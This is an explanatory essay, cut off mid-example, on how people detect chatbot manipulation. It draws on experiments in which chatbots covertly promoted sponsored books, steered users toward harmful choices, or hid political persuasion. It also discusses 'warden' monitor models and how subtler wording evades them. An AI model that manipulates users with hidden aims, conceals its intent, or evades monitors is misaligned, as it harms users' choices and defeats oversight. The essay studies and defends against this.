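Suppose Ruth and two friends, Omar and Grace, each read 100 manipulative messages and 100 honest ones, and mark the ones they think are manipulative. Marking a manipulative message is a hit, and marking an honest one is a false alarm.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers out of 200 | Likelihood ratio of a mark | Discrimination |
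|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, who trusts people | 26 | 5 | 121 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Ruth, who is suspicious | 84 | 50 | 134 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Grace | 84 | 16 | 168 | 5.3 | 2 |

Ruth catches more than three times as many manipulative messages as Omar, but she also accuses ten times as many honest writers. Psychologists distinguish two possible causes of this pattern: discrimination, the ability to tell manipulative messages from honest ones, and response bias, a general readiness to call any message manipulative.

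The usual model assumes that every message gives the reader some impression of how suspicious it is. Manipulative messages seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reader marks any message that passes a personal threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the averages for the two kinds of message, and response bias depends on where the reader puts the threshold. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the distance is

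discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Ruth scores 1 − 0 = 1. Omar's rates of 26% and 5% become −0.64 and −1.64, which also gives a score of 1. They tell the messages apart equally well, but Ruth has a lower threshold. If Omar became more suspicious, he would get results like Ruth's, not like Grace's.

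Ruth's threshold may still suit someone who gets a lot of scam calls, because they lose little by hanging up on an honest caller, but it would be a bad one to use with friends.

If everyone in a study talks to a manipulative chatbot, the study can measure how often people notice manipulation, but not how often they report it when there is none. People often say yes when asked about things that didn't happen. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a label before their chat saying that they would be talking to an AI. Afterwards, 97.8% of them remembered it, but so did 29.5% of a comparison group (150 of 509 people) who had not been shown the label.

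### A chatbot that sells sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books it showed them as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

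About 400 people took part in each of five conditions. One group used a search engine that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system favoured.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
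|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | about 12% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | about 10% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | – | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the proportion of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The 9.5% average for the chatbot that hid its intent therefore depends on both how many people noticed bias and how accurately they named the sponsored books. In that group, the books people named were sponsored 68% of the time, but only 14.6% of people noticed bias, so most failed because they didn't notice anything.

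The approximate figures in the first two rows are the detection score divided by the accuracy of those who noticed bias. These people named sponsored books only 24% of the time with the search engine and 38% with the neutral chatbot, when guessing would give about 20%. Roughly one shopper in ten seems to call a system biased without much idea of what it favors. This is the closest the study comes to a false-alarm rate, but it isn't a true one because even these systems put sponsored books first.

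Many people must have followed the chatbot's advice without noticing the promotion. When the chatbot tried to persuade, 34 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book than when it described the books neutrally, but only 22 in 100 noticed any bias. Even if it swayed everyone who noticed, it must also have swayed at least 12 others. The same calculation doesn't show this for the chatbot that hid its intent, because sponsored choices rose by about 14 in 100 and about 15 in 100 people noticed bias. It probably did change some choices unnoticed, since about 10 in 100 people reported bias even when the chatbot was neutral.

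The persuasive chatbots' methods may explain why so few people noticed the steering. Choosing a sponsored book was most strongly associated with the chatbot adding warnings about the other books and describing them flatly. The chatbots chose when to do this, so the association may not be causal. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about other books, or 29 more when hiding their intent. A shopper reads only one conversation and never sees how the same chatbot would have described the same books without a sponsor.

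Participants could give up their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. After learning about the sponsorship, only about 5% of people in the persuasion conditions changed their minds and took the money. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had made people really want the books. That may be true, but the catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, so anyone steered to the wrong one probably still had something good to read. People might react more strongly when a bad choice matters more, as with a pension.

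### Harmful advice about money and feelings

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people each considered three imaginary situations. Some were purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others were emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might have a low price but require a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

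Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version of the assistant tried to help. A second version secretly aimed to promote one harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological strategies. The researchers looked for signs of suspicion in participants' general comments, such as a remark that the assistant seemed to have an ulterior motive, but did not ask them whether it had manipulated them.

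| Decisions | Assistant | Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | People who mentioned influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 0 of 40 |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5 of 38 |
| Financial | Hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 11 of 38 |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 1 of 39 |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 3 of 37 |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and strategies | 41.5% | 4 of 41 |

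This experiment included a neutral assistant, so it measured false alarms as well as hits. Across the two manipulative assistants, 21% of people mentioned influence in the financial situations and 9% in the emotional ones. Only one person in 79 mentioned it after talking to the neutral assistant. Spontaneously mentioning influence was therefore quite good evidence that the assistant was manipulative, but most people who talked to a manipulative one didn't mention it.

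How well people could discriminate is harder to estimate, because the formula breaks down when there are no false alarms (z of zero is minus infinity). A common correction adds half a response to each count and one to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to judgments of whether a partner is human. With this correction, the discrimination score is about 1.5 for the financial situations and 0.5 for the emotional ones. But a single suspicious comment about the neutral financial assistant would have cut the financial score to about 1.0, so these numbers are not very reliable.

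The hit rates are also minimums, because people who had doubts but wrote about something else were counted as having noticed nothing. This probably lowered the number of false alarms too. But 76% to 87% of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant called it helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one, so any unreported doubts can't have been very strong.

In the financial situations, the assistant with the psychological strategies drew about twice as many suspicious comments as the one with only a hidden aim, but did no more harm. The difference in comments was not statistically significant because the groups were too small.

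The purchases were imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own money. The count of harmful shifts also includes people who moved from one harmful option to another.

### What people expect manipulation to look like

The assistant with strategies rarely used pressure that most people would recognise. Guilt trips made up 2% of its replies in the financial situations and 5% in the emotional ones. It far more often linked the harmful option to pleasant feelings (30% and 46%) or charmed the user (14% and 15%).

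*Social Influence across conversational contexts*, a survey by Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), suggests that people expect to have trouble seeing through attempts to steer them. It reviews earlier work on settings from negotiations to online grooming, and sorts 42 techniques into seven strategies: building rapport, negotiating, appealing to emotion, appealing to logic, appealing to authority, citing what other people do, and applying pressure.

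They then asked 164 people in the UK to judge 40 of the techniques, leaving out two that had confused people in a pilot study. Participants imagined someone trying to get them to hand over money, work for free or do something illegal. They placed each technique on a scale from 1 for persuasion, through 4 for manipulation, to 7 for coercion. They also rated how harmful it was, how well it would hide the speaker's intentions and how well it would work on them.

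| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harmful | Hidden | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting logical reasons | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Using humour | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 3.0 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Making the listener feel guilty | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Applying peer pressure | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Making threats | 6.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

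Of all 40 techniques, friendliness had the highest average ratings for hiding the speaker's intentions and for being likely to work, and the lowest for harm. People evidently know that a friendly manner can conceal a motive, but they can't easily use that knowledge to spot manipulation, because honest people are friendly too.

Muir and colleagues expected manipulative techniques to seem more hidden than persuasive ones, as the view of manipulation as hidden influence would predict, but they found the reverse. This is weak evidence against that view because participants already knew that the speaker wanted something from them and had read a description of each technique, which makes a guilt trip, for example, easy to spot.

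The ratings also fell into two overlapping groups. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly with persuasion and twelve with manipulation and coercion. The other ten, including emotional pleas and promises of rewards, fitted both groups about equally well. People may therefore agree about what somebody said to them and still disagree about whether it was manipulation.

The researchers compared the 21 participants who most disliked others trying to influence them with the 16 who minded least. The first group rated the techniques as more harmful, more hidden and more effective, and the difference was much the same for all seven strategies. This pattern is consistent with a response bias, which would raise suspicion of logical reasons as well as threats. The differences were small, explaining at most 1% of the variation. Because the survey had no right answers, it can't show whether the first group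 would have been better or worse at catching a real manipulator.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

These experiments all involved short encounters, but in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided the voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

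- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and then only briefly.
- Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

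The researchers asked whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, while a single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

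The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the lack of openings can't fully explain the chatbot's small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who saw at least one argument for the chatbot's side only because they were in the covert group, and it was still just 0.07 standard deviations. When basic income came up, the sentences about it usually totalled around 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

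A hidden instruction had a larger effect when people discussed the subject at length. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. It secretly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the rest a balanced account. The secret argument shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and by the end of the main experiment it had almost disappeared.

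People noticed only a small difference between the covert chatbot and the ordinary one. On a five-point scale, users of the covert chatbot agreed slightly more than users of the ordinary one that it "was trying to persuade me" (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). Both groups trusted and used their chatbot equally, but users of the covert one were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

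The covert chatbot raised users' ratings of how much it seemed to be trying to persuade them by 0.13 standard deviations, and the open conversation raised them by 1.55. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen user of the covert chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the ordinary one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the open conversation, the figure is about 86%.

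The 54% includes everyone whose chatbot never had an opportunity to make its argument. If those people noticed nothing, the effect on the others was perhaps twice as large, which is still small. Participants also knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive material, so all the groups may have been more watchful than ordinary users. The study measured whether participants noticed influence, but not whether they could identify what the chatbot was trying to persuade them of.

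### Whether hiding the aim makes steering more efficient

Neither the bookshop experiment nor the political experiment gives much support to the idea that manipulators can keep most of their influence and avoid most of the suspicion by staying hidden.

In the bookshop, people made 34 more sponsored choices per 100 with the openly persuasive chatbot than with the neutral one, and about 13 more people in 100 noticed bias. When the chatbot hid its intent, these increases were 14 and about 5, both around 60% smaller. In the political experiment, the covert chatbot's effect on opinions was about a tenth of the open conversation's, and its effect on how persuasive it seemed was about a twelfth.

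These comparisons are rough, since the true effect of the covert political chatbot could be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate. But they suggest that the chatbots escaped notice largely by persuading less. A manipulator might still prefer a less persuasive chatbot that goes unnoticed, because a small effect on millions of people can matter and a scandal could end the operation.

### Noticing and resisting are separate outcomes

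People who talked to the openly persuasive political chatbot could tell that it was trying to persuade them, yet it changed their opinions far more than the covert one changed anyone's. This isn't necessarily a failure to resist, since someone who hears a good argument from an open advocate may be right to change their mind.

With manipulative advice, too, people can notice one tactic more often than another and still follow the recommendation almost as often. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted manipulative behaviours. Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative reply. When the chatbot flattered people or agreed with them excessively, they flagged it 4% of the time and followed the recommendation 77% of the time.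 When it pretended to have human feelings or experiences, they flagged it 14% of the time and followed the recommendation 73% of the time.

People who were less easily taken in by misinformation flagged somewhat more of the manipulative replies (a correlation of 0.19), though they may just have been readier to flag replies in general, rather than better at telling which ones were manipulative. They still followed the chatbot's recommendations about as often as everyone else. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which people who correctly saw that an assistant was steering them still often picked the product it promoted.

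This might happen for ordinary reasons. Ruth may realise only after buying the washing machine that the chatbot kept praising one brand. Even if she realises sooner, she knows which way to correct her opinion but not by how much, and she may have no other source of information about the machines. She might also decide that the promoted machine is good enough.

Comparing people who noticed with people who didn't could make noticing look useless or even harmful, because a chatbot that pushes harder is both easier to notice and more likely to succeed. To measure how much noticing helps, researchers need to make a randomly chosen group of people notice and then see what they choose. The bookshop experiment came close to this with its warning and "Sponsored" labels, which raised the detection score from 17.9% to 35.1%. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%,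 a difference that could have been due to chance.

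## Warnings, training and software that help people notice

Labels like those in the bookshop experiment are one way to help people notice manipulation. Other aids teach people manipulation techniques in advance, let them check a chatbot's facts, or use a second model to monitor the conversation and give advice. To find out whether an aid helps people tell manipulative messages from honest ones or only makes them more suspicious, researchers have to test it on honest messages too, and several didn't.

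### Labels and general warnings

The bookshop's labels showed people exactly which books the chatbot was promoting. A label that marks a message as AI-written is much less informative. If messages from honest and manipulative chatbots both carry it, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it can't help people tell the two apart.

A label saying that a message is meant to persuade would also appear on honest appeals, such as a charity's. The label might not weaken the message either, judging by how well the openly persuasive political chatbot did.

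General warnings can make people doubt true claims. In one experiment, a warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones (cited in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*).

### Buttons for checking facts

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the chatbot one prompt from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The chatbot answered in either a more or a less conversational style, and people found the information more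 credible when the style was more conversational.

The chatbot also came with one of four verification options:

- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button for checking the answer, which people had to click before they could continue
- a similar button that people could ignore
- nothing.

The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did. People who chose to click may already have had doubts, which would make the optional button look more effective than it is. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone who had it clicked it.

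Every answer in the experiment was wrong, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and the results can't show whether clicking the button would also have made people doubt a correct answer. In principle, a button has an advantage over a general warning because a good check would confirm correct answers and expose wrong ones. But checking claims one at a time wouldn't catch a chatbot that misleads people by presenting only true facts that support one side.

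### Videos that teach manipulation techniques

Training could help people notice manipulative techniques as well as factual errors. Psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, warns people that someone may try to mislead them, explains a technique, and shows them a weak or harmless example of it. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one technique. The video on incoherence, for example, used a joke from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

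In six trials with about 6,500 people in total, some watched one of these videos and others watched a neutral video. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, each either manipulative or a neutral version on the same subject. The table shows how much each video widened the gap between people's ratings of the two kinds of post, in standard deviations.

| Technique taught | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
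|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A sixth trial tested the emotional language video again a year later and found somewhat larger benefits. In all the trials, people became better at recognising the technique they had just learned about, but the training had less effect on what they trusted and still less on what they wanted to share.

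Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one of them. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and a multiple-choice question about which technique the headline used. They answered correctly slightly more often than similar users who hadn't seen a video. If about half of people would have answered correctly anyway, that is four or five more correct answers per hundred. The effect was slightly smaller than the smallest one the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

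All six headlines in the YouTube test used a manipulation technique, so the test couldn't show whether someone who had just watched a video about emotional language would also have chosen that answer for a plain headline.

### The dispute over response bias

Much of the debate about inoculation concerns games. In *Bad News*, players pose as fake news producers and try to win followers with techniques such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. In early studies, people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing.

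That could reflect better discrimination or only a change in response bias. Comparing ratings of true and fake headlines doesn't fully separate the two. In the earlier example, Ruth and Omar discriminated equally well, but the gap between hits and false alarms was 34 points for Ruth and 21 for Omar. Training that only made Omar as suspicious as Ruth would widen his gap by 13 points, which would look like better discrimination.

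Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, with a measure that avoids this problem. The measure is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake one, counting ties as half. Someone who guessed would score 50%, however suspicious they were. The researchers compared people who had played one of the games with people who had played Tetris or done nothing.

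| Change after the game, in standard deviations | Inoculation game | Tetris or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Readiness to call headlines false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

On these figures, the games mainly made people more suspicious. That is a drawback, because people already seem to be slightly too suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 67 papers with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, but made more errors about true news than about false news in 203.

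Defenders of inoculation replied with a larger reanalysis that also separates discrimination from response bias. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants in total, and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. However, Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, pooling 33 of them does little to correct it.

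*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true information from false. Financial incentives helped people tell the difference without making them more suspicious. This suggests that some mistakes come from a lack of effort, which a lesson on manipulation techniques wouldn't fix.

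The disagreement may be partly because the studies set different tasks. In the video trials, people had to recognise a technique that researchers had written into a post, whereas in the game experiments they usually had to tell true news from false. A lesson on emotional language helps with the second task only if false news is more emotional than true news. The first task is more relevant to noticing manipulation, so the videos are more promising than the games. But recognising a technique in a post written to display it is probably easier than recognising it in conversation.

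### Newer trials of inoculation

In a study of 1,002 people in India, discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after they played *Bad News*. The game may not have caused this improvement, because everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, and the second set may just have been easier.

In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, swapping the pre-game and post-game sets for half of them. The chance of rating a true headline above a fake one was 73% before the game and 72% afterwards. Participants didn't become significantly more suspicious. Each test had only two true headlines, so it was a rather crude measure of how well people told true from fake, but the result doesn't support the earlier finding.

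Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that people might learn more by practising on a mixture of true and false examples and finding out which of their answers were right. Adding such exercises to *Bad News* has improved people's ability to tell true from false, but only very slightly.

A bigger problem is that nobody scrolling through social media is prompted to look for emotional manipulation. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would use the lesson unprompted. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed, watched either the inoculation video on emotional language or a neutral one, and then kept scrolling.

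The inoculation video had essentially no effect on what people liked or shared when the feed contained real posts. It also did not reduce sharing when the feed contained invented posts that used several manipulation techniques. It worked only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts written to test emotional manipulation, and its effect on sharing was small (0.16 standard deviations).

The real posts are a slightly unfair test, since an emotional post isn't necessarily manipulative and people may have had good reason to share it. The invented posts don't have this problem, and their results suggest that people can learn to recognise a technique but not think to look for it a few minutes later.

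### A chatbot that teaches logical fallacies

Unlike a video, a tutor can respond to a learner's own reasoning. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called LFTutor that argues with people about flawed passages from US presidential debates. The learner defends the passage, and the tutor tries to help them find the flaw by asking questions that expose what the argument depends on, a method called Socratic questioning.

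Suppose someone argues that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals. The tutor divides the argument into a claim (the candidate is unfit), grounds (the friend's scandals) and a warrant, the assumption that connects them (a friend's conduct reflects on the candidate). It then follows four steps:

1. It checks whether the learner has made a new point or repeated an old one.
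2. It works out what the learner's reply needs, such as an explanation of the flaw, evidence for the claim or a missing assumption.
3. It chooses one response. It explains the flaw if the learner asks, then looks for missing evidence, then for missing assumptions, and offers a counterargument only when the learner's argument is complete.
4. A second model checks that the reply follows the chosen approach.

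Much of the benefit came from keeping the chatbot from giving in. In 1,000 simulated conversations, GPT-4o with a simple prompt to act as a tutor held its position 8.7% of the time, compared with 87.9% for LFTutor, which used the same model. Twenty people then debated with both tutors and rated LFTutor more helpful, at 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.35.

Shi and colleagues evaluated the tutor's teaching but did not test whether the 20 people could then spot fallacies in new arguments. Such lessons might only make learners more suspicious, because the tutor always argues that the passage is flawed and learners never practise recognising a sound argument. A tutor built to hold its position might also refuse to concede when the learner is right.

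### A second model that watches the conversation

A second model could advise people during a conversation so they don't have to remember a lesson. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a large language model that reads a person's conversation with a chatbot. After each chatbot message, the warden either sends the person private advice or stays silent. It can't see the chatbot's hidden reasoning or block its messages, and the person can ignore the advice.

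The researchers recruited 120 people, half of whose conversations were with an honest assistant and half with one that had a hidden goal. Each person faced four decisions:

- which of two candidates to hire
- how much access to their files to give a coding assistant
- whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company's board
- which of three funds to invest in.

The manipulative assistant achieved its target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. For hiring it fell by only 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

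The warden also lowered people's chance of reaching the right decision with an honest assistant by an average of 8.6 points. It too often misclassified an honest discussion of two job candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest focus on expected returns as manipulation and encouraged people's existing worries about the worst case.

Some of these false alarms did little damage. People who became wary of giving the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to upload particular files or paste in the text instead. When the assistant in the board task was honest, the warden led more people to the better choice.

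Because the experiment included honest assistants, it allows a rough estimate of discrimination, counting each decision against the assistant's aim as a judgment that the assistant was manipulative. If people decided correctly with an honest assistant 80% of the time without a warden, and therefore 71.4% of the time with one, discrimination would rise from about 0.4 to 1.1. If the starting figure were 95%, discrimination would still rise by about 0.4. So the warden seems to have helped people distinguish manipulative assistants from honest ones, not just made them more suspicious, at least judging by their decisions.

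People may have followed the warden's advice without noticing the manipulation themselves. Wachowiak and colleagues couldn't tell whether the advice, receiving an alert, or the warden's mere presence made the difference, although their simulations suggest that the content of the advice matters.

The simulations replaced the people with language models and covered 14 kinds of decision. Wardens reduced the manipulative assistants' success from 34.7% to 12.3%, but also reduced the honest assistants' success by 14.8 points. A warden didn't have to be as capable as the model it was monitoring. Manipulation succeeded 13.5% of the time with the weakest wardens and 10.8% with the strongest. Telling the target model to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

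In the simulations, wardens sent high-risk alerts more than twice as often when the assistant was manipulative as when it was honest. Medium-risk alerts were less common with manipulative assistants than with honest ones, so they were, if anything, weak evidence of honesty. A user who treated every alert as a sign of manipulation would often be wrong.

A manipulator who expected a warden could also try to get past it with subtler wording, which often worked against the detectors in the Persuaficial experiments.

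### What each aid costs

| Aid | Effort for the user | False alarms | Dependence on another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or general warning | Almost none | General warnings can lower belief in true headlines | Whoever decides what to label |
| Fact-checking button | A click and some reading for each answer | Unknown, because the test used only false answers | The sources behind the check |
| Video or game | About 90 seconds for a video, and at least 7.5 minutes for *Bad News* in the Indian trial | Disputed | None after the training |
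| Socratic tutor | 5 to 10 rounds of debate per session | Unknown, because the tutor discussed only flawed arguments | The tutor, during lessons |
| Warden | Reading its advice during the conversation | 8.6 fewer right decisions per 100 conversations with honest assistants | A second model that reads the whole conversation |

Training is the only one of these aids that people can use during a phone call or an argument at home. With a warden, people have less to remember, but the warden can itself be wrong. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, which helps them benefit from good advice but also makes bad advice more harmful. Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a warden could be biased against some people's values. Running the model on the user's own device would address some of the privacy concerns, but not that bias.

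Whether a warden's false alarms are worth tolerating depends on how often people meet manipulative assistants. In the experiment, they met them half the time. If only 10 in 1,000 conversations were manipulative and the warden had the same effects, it would prevent 3 or 4 bad decisions but cause about 85 people to miss the right decision with an honest assistant. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, at least one conversation in five would have to be manipulative for the warden to do more good than harm.

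The two mistakes often aren't equally harmful. Giving a coding assistant one file instead of a folder is a small inconvenience, while putting savings into the wrong fund can lose a lot of money. If falling for manipulation did ten times as much harm as wrongly distrusting an honest assistant, the warden would be worth using when at least about one conversation in 40 was manipulative. The case for using a warden is therefore stronger when a stranger's chatbot offers investments than for leaving it on during every chat.

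## How to check whether a premise was established

A warden or a fact-checking button checks claims for the user, but people can do some of this themselves by going back over a conversation to see how a claim was introduced. This is easier with a written conversation than a spoken one. People use "established" in two senses, so it helps to decide first which one is meant.

### Agreed premises and supported premises

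A premise is agreed if the participants knowingly accepted it in the conversation, and supported if there is evidence for it. Two flatmates might agree that their landlord will pay for a new cooker, although neither has read the lease, so their premise is agreed but unsupported. If instead the lease does say so, and one flatmate relies on this without telling the other, the premise is supported but not agreed.

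The philosopher Charles Hamblin discussed a version of this distinction in his 1970 book *Fallacies*. McMaster University's course notes on the book list three standards he considered for an argument's premises: that they are true, that someone knows them to be true, or that the people arguing accept them. Hamblin settled on acceptance. He thought that in practice an argument is good if it goes from accepted premises by accepted steps, even if a premise is false. He was describing how people judge arguments rather than how they should. One contributor to the notes objects that knowledge is too strict and mere acceptance too weak, and suggests that some mixture might work.

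Checking for both agreement and support is one such mixture. A premise can pass both checks without being known to be true, since there can be good evidence for a premise that later turns out to be false. If nobody agreed to a premise, the participants need to discuss it. But when they have no evidence for it, more discussion may only make them surer, so one of them has to find out whether it is true.

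### Keeping a commitment record

Hamblin pictured conversation as a game in which each speaker has a "commitment-store", a running list that can change with every turn. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). A commitment record shows what each speaker has asserted, conceded, challenged or withdrawn. Speakers who assert a claim have to defend it if asked, while those who concede one only have to let the other person argue from it. Speakers who challenge a claim are asking for a reason, and those who withdraw one take it off their own list.

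Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, treats a commitment as something to infer from what people say and do, not as a state of mind such as a belief, so a reader can compile a record of commitments from a transcript.

Walton applies the idea to the question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" The question is reasonable if the person has already admitted cheating, which the record would show. If she hasn't, she can reply that the questioner should first ask whether she ever cheated. In the formal rules Walton describes, someone who answers yes without qualification becomes committed to what the question presupposes. That is a good reason to object before answering, but it seems harsh on a person who didn't notice the presupposition, so someone checking a real conversation should write "answered without objecting" instead of "conceded".

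Everyday commitments are often unspoken. Walton imagines a man, Smith, who has often told his wife that family comes before work. When their daughter falls ill at day care, he wants to stay in a business meeting. His wife can reasonably ask whether he is really more committed to his job. Walton calls commitments inferred this way the "dark side" of the record. In one of his formal games, these commitments are on a hidden list. If a player denies one, it moves to the open list, where the opponent can use it.

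Real conversations have no list of the claims each person has accepted. Someone who says "You obviously think so too" may have read the other person correctly or may be making it up. Walton suggests asking the other person whether they are committed to the claim. Until somebody has asked, it is safer not to count the premise as agreed.

Whether a premise was established also depends on the kind of conversation. In what Walton calls an inquiry, people try to prove something from premises they have already established, and they want to avoid withdrawing any of them later. In a negotiation, a commitment is a concession. Someone who says "Fine, £650" after an hour of haggling over how much of the household budget to spend on a fridge has agreed to spend the money, but hasn't agreed that the fridge is worth it. Conversations about what to buy usually mix inquiry and negotiation, so one person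 can easily quote the other's concession later as if it had been a finding.

### The steps of the check

Combined with what linguists know about presuppositions and hedges, the commitment record suggests a way of checking a single premise:

1. State the premise as a plain sentence. "The leak upstairs" becomes "There is a leak upstairs."
2. Find the first place where it appeared in any form.
3. Note who introduced it, and whether they asserted it, asked about it, implied it or presupposed it.
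4. Find the reason, if anyone gave one.
5. See whether anyone else knowingly accepted it, for example by discussing it and then saying yes.
6. Compare the first wording with the latest to see whether it has grown stronger.
7. Check the reason against something outside the conversation, such as a bill, a measurement or a person with nothing to gain.
8. Keep the premise, qualify it or withdraw it, then revisit whatever anyone built on it.

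The first step makes the others easier because people can argue with a sentence more readily than with a noun phrase. The last step is easy to forget, but if Tom stops blaming the neighbours for the damp patch and still sends them the bill, withdrawing the premise has achieved nothing.

### A worked example

Marcus and Helen are deciding whether to replace their fridge.

1. Marcus says, "The fridge was humming again last night. It might be the compressor."
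2. Helen says, "Could be. It's nine years old."
3. Marcus says, "My brother's made the same noise, and a new compressor cost him £300."
4. Helen says, "That's a lot. How much is a new fridge?"
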